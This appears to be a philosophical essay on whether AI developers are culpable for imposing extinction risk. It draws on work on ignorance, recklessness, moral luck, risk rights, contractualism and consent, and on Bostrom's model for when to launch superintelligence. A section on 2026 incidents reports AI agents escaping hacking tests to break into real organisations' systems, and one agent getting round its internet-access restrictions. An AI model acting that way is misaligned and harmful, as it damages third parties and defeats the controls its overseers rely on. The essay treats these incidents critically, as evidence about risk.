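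Price admits that his rule is crude. One in 10 million per flight is tolerable partly because each crash kills a few hundred people at most, and he doesn't say whether his ceiling applies to each release, each year or the whole enterprise. The rule is most useful for deciding when a risk deserves attention. It avoids infinities and doesn't require anyone to assign a monetary value to humanity. But a company can't use it to decide which precautions are worth their cost, which was the purpose of Hand's formula.

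### Whether ignorance excuses

Both rules assume that somebody is thinking about the risk. Many people whose work contributes to AI are not thinking about it, and philosophers disagree about whether that excuses them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who works in a fitness centre and presses a button that he takes to be a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems to have an excuse, unless he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it or ignored a warning sign above the button. Holly Smith, whose 1983 paper is the classic discussion, called this kind of earlier failure a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant later. People are not always culpable for failing to know what they ought to know. FitzPatrick's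 *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) repeats Smith's example of a doctor who ought to have known about a side effect described in a medical journal's supplement, but whose nurse had accidentally thrown the supplement away before the doctor saw it.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen ask what would make John culpable for throwing away the booklet. If he had no idea that it mattered, he was ignorant then too, and we have to look for an earlier failure. The search can stop only at something he did while fully aware that he ought not to do it, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia. If his history contains no such episode, he is not to blame for Mary's arm. Rosen adds that other people's minds, and even our own, are too opaque for us to identify these episodes with any confidence, so we should suspend judgement about blame. Both apply the argument to moral ignorance as well.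 Someone who blamelessly believes that a wrong act is right has the same excuse as someone who is blamelessly mistaken about a button.

Zimmerman and Rosen's argument starts from the reasonable thought that it is unfair to blame people for acting on ignorance that was not their fault. But it has the odd result here that a chief executive who has always been sincerely sure he is benefiting humanity is blameless, because he has never acted against his own judgement, while an employee who thinks she ought to resign but keeps going to work can be blamed.

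FitzPatrick replies that we can often recognise akrasia. He knows, for example, while eating his third helping of ice cream in a week, that he shouldn't be having it. He also argues that when someone cuts a corner to save money and then hides it, the best explanation is often that she knew she shouldn't have done it.

His more important reply is that culpable ignorance does not require akrasia. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his treatment of the poor families of Bedford Falls is merely aggressive. Potter may never have acted against his own judgement. But he had a decent education and has lived for years among people who disagree with him, and he has dismissed their views out of arrogance and complacency. On FitzPatrick's account, ignorance is culpable if a person could reasonably have been expected to correct it, given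 his abilities and opportunities, but failed to do so, either through akrasia or through the culpable exercise of vices such as overconfidence, laziness, dogmatism or incuriosity.

Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect Potter to correct vices that he does not recognise as vices, since from his own point of view he has no reason to. FitzPatrick's description of Potter contains a fairly good answer. Potter would never rely on a single firm of analysts with a vested interest when buying shares, so he knows what critical scrutiny is but doesn't apply it to his own conduct. The same is true of software companies, which do not normally let a programmer be the only person to check their own code.

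George Sher goes further, holding that a person can be to blame without any vice or earlier failing. His example is a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, becomes involved in a long dispute at her children's school, and forgets about the dog, which collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is blameworthy because she could and should have remembered. Critics reply that remembering is something that happens to people, so it is hard to see how she controlled it. Attributionists instead hold that people are culpable for ignorance whenever it is due to a lack of moral concern, whether or not they realised that they ought to find out more, according to Wieland (2020) in *Ethics of ignorance*.

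A less well-known reply, by Alexander Guerrero, is probably the most useful here. He argues that a person who does something while unsure whether it is permissible can be to blame even if her uncertainty is nobody's fault. By 2026 most people in the AI industry were at best unsure about the risk, and few were ignorant of it in the way that John was ignorant of the button.

### What a developer can be expected to know

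FitzPatrick's test depends on what people could have found out. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, though he did not say this meant extinction.

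None of this proves that the risk is large. Experts can all be wrong, and people who build a technology may have commercial reasons to call it powerful. But it makes complete ignorance hard to excuse in someone who works for an AI company. Her own chief executive may have signed the statement, so she is not like the doctor whose nurse lost the supplement.

She can also be expected to know that serious people disagree. Richards and colleagues, one of whom is a vice president at Google, call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They argue that species wipe out others by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, not through intelligence. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They think that AI can do none of these things on its own.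 It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power generation and manufacturing were all fully automated, which would take a long time and allow people to intervene at every stage.

This is a reason to expect some warning, but the argument works only if somebody acts on the warning. A developer who relies on these checkpoints should know what they are and be ready to stop when she reaches one. Richards and colleagues also accept that extinction is possible, and that badly designed AI of ordinary intelligence could kill millions of people if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

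They also argue, less convincingly, that most AI researchers must at some level think extinction is a remote prospect. Their reasoning is that researchers who really believed in the danger would want to stop all research at once or even bomb the data centres, and most want neither and go on working. Most researchers may indeed think extinction is remote, but people often carry on with things they believe to be dangerous. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk is reckless.

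When an editorial in *Nature* described talk of existential risk as fearmongering, Price called its dismissive tone "little short of reckless". He thinks the two sides carry different burdens of proof, because we lose some time and money if the worried scientists are wrong but could lose everything if those who dismiss them are. He is right about the asymmetry, though it is a clearer reason to pay attention to the risk than to accept any particular estimate of it.

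### Three versions of the engineer

Imagine three engineers who each release the same improved coding assistant. The worried engineer puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. The incurious one has never looked into the risk. The sceptical one has looked into it carefully and concluded that it is negligible.

The worried engineer can't dismiss her 5 percent as just a feeling, because it is her own estimate of the danger. It is also 500,000 times Price's ceiling. She can fairly say that it covers the whole industry and that her release accounts for very little of it. But suppose she thinks that stopping her release would remove one-millionth of the risk. Going ahead would then add a one in 20 million chance of killing eight billion people, or 400 deaths on average. Since she is aware of that risk, she is reckless if she runs it without adequate justification.

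Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse her unless she also believed that, all things considered, she ought not to release the product. Rosen would excuse her even if she thought the release was morally wrong but was convinced that her promotion mattered more than morality, because he counts that conviction as ignorance of how strong moral reasons are. This is hard to accept because it makes a person easier to excuse the more selfish she is.

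The incurious engineer is unaware of the risk, so at worst she is negligent. Whether she is depends a good deal on her job. She sells a tool to AI researchers, so she has more reason to think about superintelligence than a programmer at a dental practice does, and she could find the 2023 statement in about ten minutes. If she never considered the question because nothing beyond her work interests her, FitzPatrick would probably blame her for that. She is more culpable if she has suspected for some time that the answer would be unwelcome and has avoided the subject for that reason. Aquinas called this affected ignorance, and even Rosen would hold her responsible for it.

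She might reply that none of her colleagues has looked into it either. Custom sometimes counts, and Hand left open whether barge owners in New York could follow local practice at night. But in an 1843 case he cited, the court held the owners of a schooner liable for leaving nobody on board in Provincetown harbour, even though that was the custom there.

The sceptical engineer has the best defence. FitzPatrick allows that virtuous, reasonable and reflective people can disagree about background facts that are hard to establish, and that some of them may then act wrongly without deserving blame. Under the Code, the engineer is not reckless, since she does not believe she is running a substantial risk. She is also not negligent if a reasonable person could have reached the same conclusion.

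Her difficulty is that a risk of extinction has to be very small to count as negligible. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that Richards and colleagues are right, and thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent if they are wrong. The risk is then at least one in 10,000, a thousand times Price's ceiling. To get below that ceiling, she has to be more certain than the evidence probably allows. She can more easily argue that her own release makes almost no difference, but that defence relies on the same calculation as the worried engineer's, using a smaller number.

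The worried engineer ends up more exposed to blame than the incurious one, which may seem unfair, since she took the trouble to investigate the risk. But she also has a choice that the incurious engineer has never noticed. She can delay the release, restrict it, raise the matter with her manager, or decide that the benefits justify the risk and say why.

### When the accident happens again

In 2026 AI companies caused unintended harm during research partly meant to find out how dangerous their systems were. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April,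 and disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Nobody at either company seems to have wanted any of this. Whether the first break-in was negligent depends on whether a reasonable laboratory would have foreseen that agents with hacking skills might get out of the test. It seems reasonable to expect that foresight, since the test was meant to measure those skills. Checking that a test is properly sealed off is also a small burden compared with the harm of attacking a stranger's computers.

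Repeating an accident bears on whether a company was reckless only if the earlier accident made people more aware of the danger. If nobody noticed the April breach until after the later ones, the company was no more aware of the danger on the third occasion than on the first, and its fault would be poor monitoring, which is a form of negligence. Once it has discovered the breach, it can no longer say that the danger had not occurred to it. Because these companies published what had happened, their competitors can't say so either.

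Even then, a company that is aware of a risk is reckless only if it also disregards it. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got round the restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. By then the company had paused some of its work and strengthened its controls, so it had not ignored the problem. But the controls may still have been inadequate, and someone who takes a known danger seriously but does too little about it can be reckless if the remaining risk is large and he has no good reason to take it.

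The *Challenger* disaster is a clearer case. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the space shuttle's booster rockets, had warned their managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe with loss of life. The night before the launch in January 1986, they argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch. According to Price, NASA officials said they were appalled, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and told NASA to go ahead. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. The managers did not intend the deaths or think them certain, but their engineers had warned them about the seals.

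None of the 2026 incidents came near a catastrophe, and a company that is reckless about break-ins is not necessarily reckless about extinction. The Code requires fault for each element of an offence, so awareness of one risk does not count as awareness of another. The incidents do bear on the sceptics' case, because they fit the claim that flawed systems are dangerous well before superintelligence and make it harder to be confident that people will keep control at each checkpoint.

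### When a gamble comes off

If the singularity arrives and everything goes well, the worried engineer's company will not apologise, and events may seem to have shown that the company was right.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem in 1976, in a pair of papers both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel considers a man who has had too much to drink and whose car swerves onto the pavement. His offence is fairly minor if the pavement is empty, but if he kills someone walking there, other people will blame him far more severely, and so will he. Yet he had no control over whether anyone was there. We seem to believe both that people are to blame only for what they control and that the driver who kills is much worse than the driver who is lucky, and Nagel did not think either belief was easy to give up.

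Zimmerman gives up the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he holds that the consequences of a wrong act, even foreseen ones, add nothing to the blame a person deserves for deciding to do it. The lucky driver is then as blameworthy as the unlucky one, although he is responsible for no death. Likewise, a company that risked everyone's lives would be as blameworthy if no disaster followed as if one did.

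Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will become a great artist, and Williams thinks only success could justify his choice. An AI executive might hope to be justified in the same way. But Williams adds that even a successful painter may be unable to justify his choice to the people he left behind, and that success would justify it, if at all, only in his own eyes.

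Zimmerman's answer is better for deciding whether someone was reckless. Recklessness depends on how a person treats a risk at the time, when she doesn't yet know the outcome. The law partly reflects this, since police can charge a man with reckless driving even if he has hit nobody. Whether he has also wronged the people he endangered is a separate question.

A good outcome is some evidence about the size of the risk, but usually not much. NASA's managers said they were aiming at one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the figure at about one in 100. Even if the engineers were right, 24 shuttle flights in a row would have nearly a four in five chance of all ending safely, and each landing would make a manager a little surer that the engineers worried too much. With extinction the evidence is even more one-sided, because nobody would survive to look back on a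 gamble that failed.

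## Exposing people to a risk they have not accepted

A reckless driver who gets home without hitting anyone deserves blame, but it is less clear whether he has wronged the pedestrians he passed. None of them was hurt, and most never noticed him. If an AI company risks everyone's lives and no disaster follows, the whole world will be in the same position as those pedestrians.

### Wrongs without harm

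In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) describes Smith and Jones finding a pistol on a table. Neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. Nothing happens, and the magazine turns out to be empty. Jones was never in real danger, but Smith plainly should not have done it, and Steigleder adds that this would be true even if Jones had not noticed. Smith's act was wrong because a reasonable person would have had to assume beforehand that the pistol might be loaded.

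Someone who thinks that only actual harm can wrong people can still say that Smith deserves blame for being willing to risk Jones's life, just as a man deserves blame for sticking pins into a doll in the hope of killing his neighbour. On this view, neither Jones nor the neighbour has grounds for complaint. The view is consistent, but it gives Jones no more grounds for complaint than anyone else who hears the story has. Most people in Jones's place would think that Smith owed them, in particular, an apology.

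The best argument on her side comes from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose work Steigleder summarises. Suppose a toxin in the air of a factory gives a severe lung disease to 25 percent of the men who breathe it. Perhaps a quarter of them have a trait that makes them vulnerable and the rest are immune. Then no individual worker has a 25 percent chance of getting the disease. He will either get it or not, and the figure only reflects our ignorance about which. Perry concludes that risks are not harms. He still thinks imposing them can infringe people's rights, because people have a secondary interest in not being exposed. But it is hard to see what the factory has done to the immune workers.

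Others reply that a risk can itself be a harm. Claire Finkelstein distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists her and Adriana Placani among those who judge a risk by whether it harms the person who bears it. In an example Steigleder adapts from Finkelstein, an airline lets a full plane take off with a defect that could stop an engine. It seems natural to say that the airline has made every passenger worse off, even if the plane lands safely.

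John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but thinks they restrict people's autonomy. He compares them to hidden traps, which close off paths a person could have safely taken, whether or not he knows about them. If all the red cars of some model explode and the blue ones do not, a buyer has lost the option of safely driving a red one. Steigleder objects that holes dug in a pavement also restrict where people can walk, but the workmen infringe nobody's rights if they fence the holes off, which suggests that the danger matters more than the lost options.

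Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, look instead at the power of the person who imposes the risk. As van de Poel reports their view, a risk is acceptable to the extent that it does not let that person exercise arbitrary power over other people's range of safe options. This concern applies rather well to the leading AI companies, where a few executives largely decide how much danger everyone else lives with. But domination can't be the only thing that makes a risk unacceptable. If a fair and accountable regulator took over the decision and chose the same risk, the domination might disappear, but the people exposed would be no safer.

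Steigleder's own argument is simpler. If I have a duty not to kill you, I can't be entirely free to make your death more likely, because I would then be free to do things that may turn out to violate that duty. This argument doesn't depend on whether a risk is a harm, but it may prohibit far too much.

### A right against every risk

Driving to work exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death, and lighting a gas stove exposes neighbours to a small risk of explosion. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could do anything. This is often called the paralysis problem, and a theory of risk has to solve it without denying that people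 have any right against risk.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered whether a society could let people impose risks on others as long as they paid for any harm that resulted. He thought this was not enough for harms that people dread, because they would still fear an attacker even if they knew he would have to compensate them. He concluded that a society may forbid some risky acts in advance, but that it must then compensate the people the ban disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive but might never have had an accident.

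Sven Ove Hansson treats risks as things people exchange. Van de Poel quotes Hansson's criterion that a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". For example, two drivers endanger each other, and both benefit from the roads. Steigleder replies that this doesn't cover a cyclist who never drives. Hansson could say that the cyclist imposes other risks on drivers and that the risks balance out overall, but this would be difficult to check.

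Steigleder argues that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that carry risks for others. Banning a risky act certainly takes away a freedom, but the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. He therefore generally permits a risk if the harm would be slight, if the person taking the risk could make up for it, or if she can control the danger well enough. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition that the author inscribed to the owner's grandfather. Careful driving is permissible, even though a crash would be terrible, because the driver can control the risk.

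All other risks are forbidden unless there is a special reason for them. These risks include any risk of catastrophe, even one that looks controllable. Steigleder accepts three such reasons: the people affected agree, someone else's more important rights are at stake, or the risk is a necessary part of a practice that protects everyone from something worse. Criminal courts, for example, sometimes convict innocent people, but a society without courts would protect people's rights less well. When a society relies on this third reason, it has to act as an insurer and look after the people who are harmed.

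This gives fairly sensible results for the risks of the engineer's coding assistant. If the assistant damages a customer's invoicing system, her company can pay for the repair, so she may take that risk as long as she is careful. She can't control a singularity or pay for the damage it does, so she needs one of the three special reasons to risk causing one.

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, asks whether people could repair the loss a risk might cause. She explores two principles. Under the first, it is wrong to risk a harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. Under the second, it is wrong to risk a harm that is reparable in principle but too large for anyone to realistically repair.

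### When nobody is left to compensate

Extinction is a hard case for Nozick's approach, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company could try paying in advance. Suppose that a release carries a one in 20 million chance of killing everyone and that a life is worth 10 million dollars, as in the earlier calculations. The fair price would be 50 cents each, or 4 billion dollars for the whole world. That might make the company reconsider. But people could not opt out of the risk by refusing the 50 cents, as they could refuse an ordinary price.

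The answer is less clear under Hansson's criterion. A risk of extinction is equitable in one respect, because it falls on everyone alike, but the benefits are much less equal. An AI company's shareholder may become very rich, while a farmer in Bangladesh may gain little. The farmer also imposes no comparable risk on the shareholder, so it is odd to call this an exchange. If the technology did work to the farmer's advantage, for instance through better medicine, Hansson might allow the risk.

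Good could appeal to Steigleder's third reason. If Good was right that people need an ultraintelligent machine to survive, taking the risk might be the only way to avoid a greater one. But society could not act as an insurer, since it would have perished along with the people it insured. Steigleder also says that with catastrophic risks it may be right to accept precautions that are too strong rather than too weak, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe.

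Of Hayenhjelm's principles, the first deals most directly with extinction, because humanity is a kind of thing and nobody could bring it back. But it is hard to keep the principle from forbidding trivial acts too. Unless it ignores sufficiently small probabilities, it seems to forbid even crossing the street, since a trivial act can lead to catastrophe, as one did in Sarajevo. If it does ignore them, the engineer will naturally say that the probability of her release causing a catastrophe is small enough to ignore.

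### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them together. They think we should save Ann's life rather than spare a million strangers a headache, because no single stranger has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

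This is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) proposes that we consider people's complaints before the outcome is known and discount each possible harm by its probability. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about a thousand children will probably die.

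If we judge by the outcome, as Scanlon originally did, we should choose the first vaccine, since a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick chooses the second. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about her would give her the second, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If she dies, the doctors can still tell her parents that they did what was best for her, given what they knew.

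This is very persuasive as long as the person who bears the risk also benefits from it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers someone who bears the risk without benefiting. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, and he loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people are in his situation, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will probably be hurt. On Frick's approach, Jeb's complaint before the accident is tiny, and the passengers' interest in travelling easily outweighs it. Weighing the eventual loss of an arm instead would ground the planes, which seems too strict.

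Endörfer thinks we should allow the flights and compensate Jeb properly for his arm. But he argues that a theory based only on complaints people have before the accident can't explain why we owe him that much. If an arm is worth a million dollars, Jeb's complaint beforehand was worth only one dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection, and it applies to anyone who gets little from AI but shares its dangers.

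Rüger has a different objection. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at all the others, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will tell you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under Frick's approach, you should therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box.

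Rüger doesn't see why opaque boxes should make a moral difference, and he seems right. A danger should not be easier for a company to justify merely because the company doesn't know who the victims will be. Frick could fairly reply that a company must make reasonable efforts to find out, but that doesn't help in the glass box case, where nobody can find out.

### Two policies for eight billion people

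Suppose a government has to choose between two policies that bring the same benefits. One, the gamble, has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. The other, the lottery, is certain to kill a random 1 percent of them. Under both policies, each person has a 1 percent chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Someone worried about extinction will probably say the gamble is worse, but it is hard to explain why.

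Under Frick's theory, there is no difference between the lottery and the gamble, at least as far as people's own deaths are concerned, because each person has the same complaint beforehand. The gamble seems better if we consider which harms are foreseeable. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. Someone is almost certain to die in the lottery, so its victims' complaints count in full. But there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies in the gamble, so we may be able to discount the complaints against it.

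People now alive also have ordinary reasons to prefer the gamble. A family of five has nearly a 5 percent chance of losing someone in the lottery, but a 1 percent chance in the gamble. Someone who knows 300 people will lose three of them on average in the lottery, while in the gamble, all 300 will most likely survive. The gamble also treats people more equally, since nobody benefits from a policy that has killed someone else.

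The obvious difference is that almost eight billion people would survive the lottery. They could look after the orphans, repeal the policy and have children of their own. If the gamble went wrong, there would be no later generations. But contractualists can't easily appeal to people who would never exist, because those people cannot complain. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that people in the far future typically have only extremely weak claims on us to reduce catastrophic risk for their sake, whether we judge before or after the outcome. This is a serious problem for contractualism if extinction is bad mainly because the future is lost.

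Hayenhjelm's first principle does separate the two policies, because humanity would survive the lottery. Living people may also have a stronger complaint of their own against the gamble. A woman who has spent her life recording a dying language, or raising grandchildren, loses more if nobody outlives her. A contractualist can count that loss because it is hers. But a man who cares only about his immediate family may still reasonably prefer the gamble. The belief that the gamble is worse for everyone therefore depends mostly on the value of the future that would be lost.

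Even if a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 80 million people chosen at random, it is far too bad to justify building a coding assistant. No company would ask for permission to kill that many people in return for a better product.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins with a much smaller gamble. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all of you, and you of course say no.

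Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. He admits that in Altman's case nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the possible benefits are far greater than five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. Altman has also asked hardly anyone for their agreement, whereas the driver asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all of these differences give Altman more reason for restraint. That seems right about the failure to ask, but less clear about the unknown probability, which might be well below 1 percent. Häggström has to argue separately that the risk is high. Whether anyone has agreed to the risk is also a separate question from how large a risk the benefits could justify.

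The taxi example is useful mainly because it makes permission look easy to get. The driver can ask all three passengers in a few seconds. If your sister wanted to jump and you did not, the driver would have to stop, and nobody would think this unfair to her. But with eight billion passengers, someone will always refuse.

In medicine, each patient decides whether to accept the risk of an operation. Häggström doubts that this kind of informed consent can be extended to large engineering projects. Giving everyone a veto would block any project that affects many people, and would stop the technological progress that has made people so much richer. But people without a veto can't opt out, so Hansson says it is misleading to speak of informed consent. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. He says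 that neither condition is met at present.

If 60 percent of people voted to risk a singularity, the other 40 percent would still not have consented to it. Democracies do claim the authority to expose people to serious dangers against their will, for instance by conscripting them in wartime, but having that authority is different from having people's consent. One country's voters also could not exercise it for everyone. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave most of the people at risk without a say. Häggström wants regulation in the United States to be followed by binding international agreements.

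A vote could still make imposing the risk less wrong. In Maheshwari and Nyholm's terms, a company that had to win and keep public approval would have less arbitrary power over other people's safety. That is a good reason to hold a vote, even if we do not call the result consent.

### Public permission for superintelligence

Samuel (2024), writing for Vox, applies a Roman proverb to superintelligent AI: "What touches all should be decided by all." She compares the decision to build such AI with the decision to send messages to extraterrestrials, who might conquer us or give us an encyclopedia.

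She also considers the objection that people consent to AI by using it. Buying a product shows that a customer wants it. But the engineer's customers want fewer bugs, and we can't infer that they accept a risk of extinction, just as we can't infer that someone who buys a plane ticket accepts global warming. Even if the customers did accept the risk, they could accept it only for themselves, and a shepherd who has never touched a computer faces the same risk.

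Altman once seemed to agree that people outside the industry should have a say. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes him on letting people elect representatives to a governance board, because otherwise he would wonder why a few people got to decide what happened to him. The article complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever asked the public whether it wants their systems.

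The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it. They include Steve Bannon and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

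Under the second condition, the public would still have to approve superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it was safe, perhaps because it could take away people's work and political power without killing anyone. But the signatories do not say how much support is enough, or whose support counts. The Statement does not yet cover the engineer's work, since a program that finds bugs is not superintelligent, although AI researchers may use it to build something that is.

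Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64 percent agreement with this position and 5 percent support for the status quo. The other 31 percent chose neither. Given these figures, a company can hardly claim the public's tacit consent. But the position is worded in a way that makes it easy to accept. Someone can agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and still be eager to have it, and the signatories' demand does not mention any downside of waiting. People might answer quite differently if a pollster asked whether they would delay a cure for cancer by ten years to reduce a small risk of extinction. Häggström thinks a silent majority, at least in the West, favours slowing down. He may well be right, but these respondents are not yet the well-informed electorate he asks for.

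Leaving the decision to experts would raise the same difficulty. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant approach in the study of existential risk does not represent the values of most people. Experts may be better than voters at estimating the chance of a disaster, but that does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Technologies that nobody voted on

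The usual reply is that people have never waited for permission of this kind before introducing a major technology. Nobody held a referendum on the printing press, electricity, the car or the internet. Each of them hurt people who had not agreed to it, and most of us are glad to have them. If their inventors had needed the world's approval first, we might still not have them.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a vote on every new product. The engineer doesn't need a vote to fix her customers' bugs. But the reply is less convincing about a singularity. Although the public never consented to cars, cars killed people a few at a time, and over a century the survivors could demand licences, speed limits and seat belts. An irreversible loss of control would not leave people the chance to demand safeguards afterwards.

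Häggström finds one earlier case of people risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists thought the explosion probably would not ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they were not certain. Three of them looked into it more closely, and their report called ignition very unlikely but said that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead without anyone asking the rest of the world.

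The physicists were working in secret during a war, so they could not have asked the public to accept the risk. AI companies have no such excuse, since their leaders discuss the danger in public. These leaders also consider the danger much more likely. The physicists thought igniting the atmosphere was very unlikely, while Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25 percent, though he is not estimating the chance of extinction.

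## How much risk the benefits could justify

You would refuse the taxi driver's offer to jump the bridge as it opens, because it would save you only five minutes. But suppose your father is having a heart attack beside you and the only hospital is across the canal. A 1 percent chance of a fatal crash might then be worth taking, at least for him. Some people who want superintelligence soon think everyone is in roughly the father's position, since everyone alive today is going to die.

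### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a version of this argument, although he has spent much of his career warning about human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and will probably die within months. With it, he may die on the table, but if he survives he gains many years of better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

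He counts only the interests of people alive now, which makes his approach person-affecting. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person can expect about 40 more years, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. A person who faced that chance every year would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

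(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 percent. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, x would have to be below about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, the limit would be 67 percent.

Bostrom has since said that calling a 97 percent risk acceptable based on this model would be misleading, because the model leaves out a great deal. The figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3 percent annually, as he does in some of his later models, lowers the simple model's limit from 97 percent to 44 percent.

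### When to launch

In practice, people could also launch later, when safety research has made a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom therefore builds a second model in which the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Roughly speaking, it pays to wait another year as long as the year's fall in the risk is larger than a person's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The best waiting time is

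t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching at once. With a risk today of 50 percent and Bostrom's figures for life expectancy, it gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
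|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

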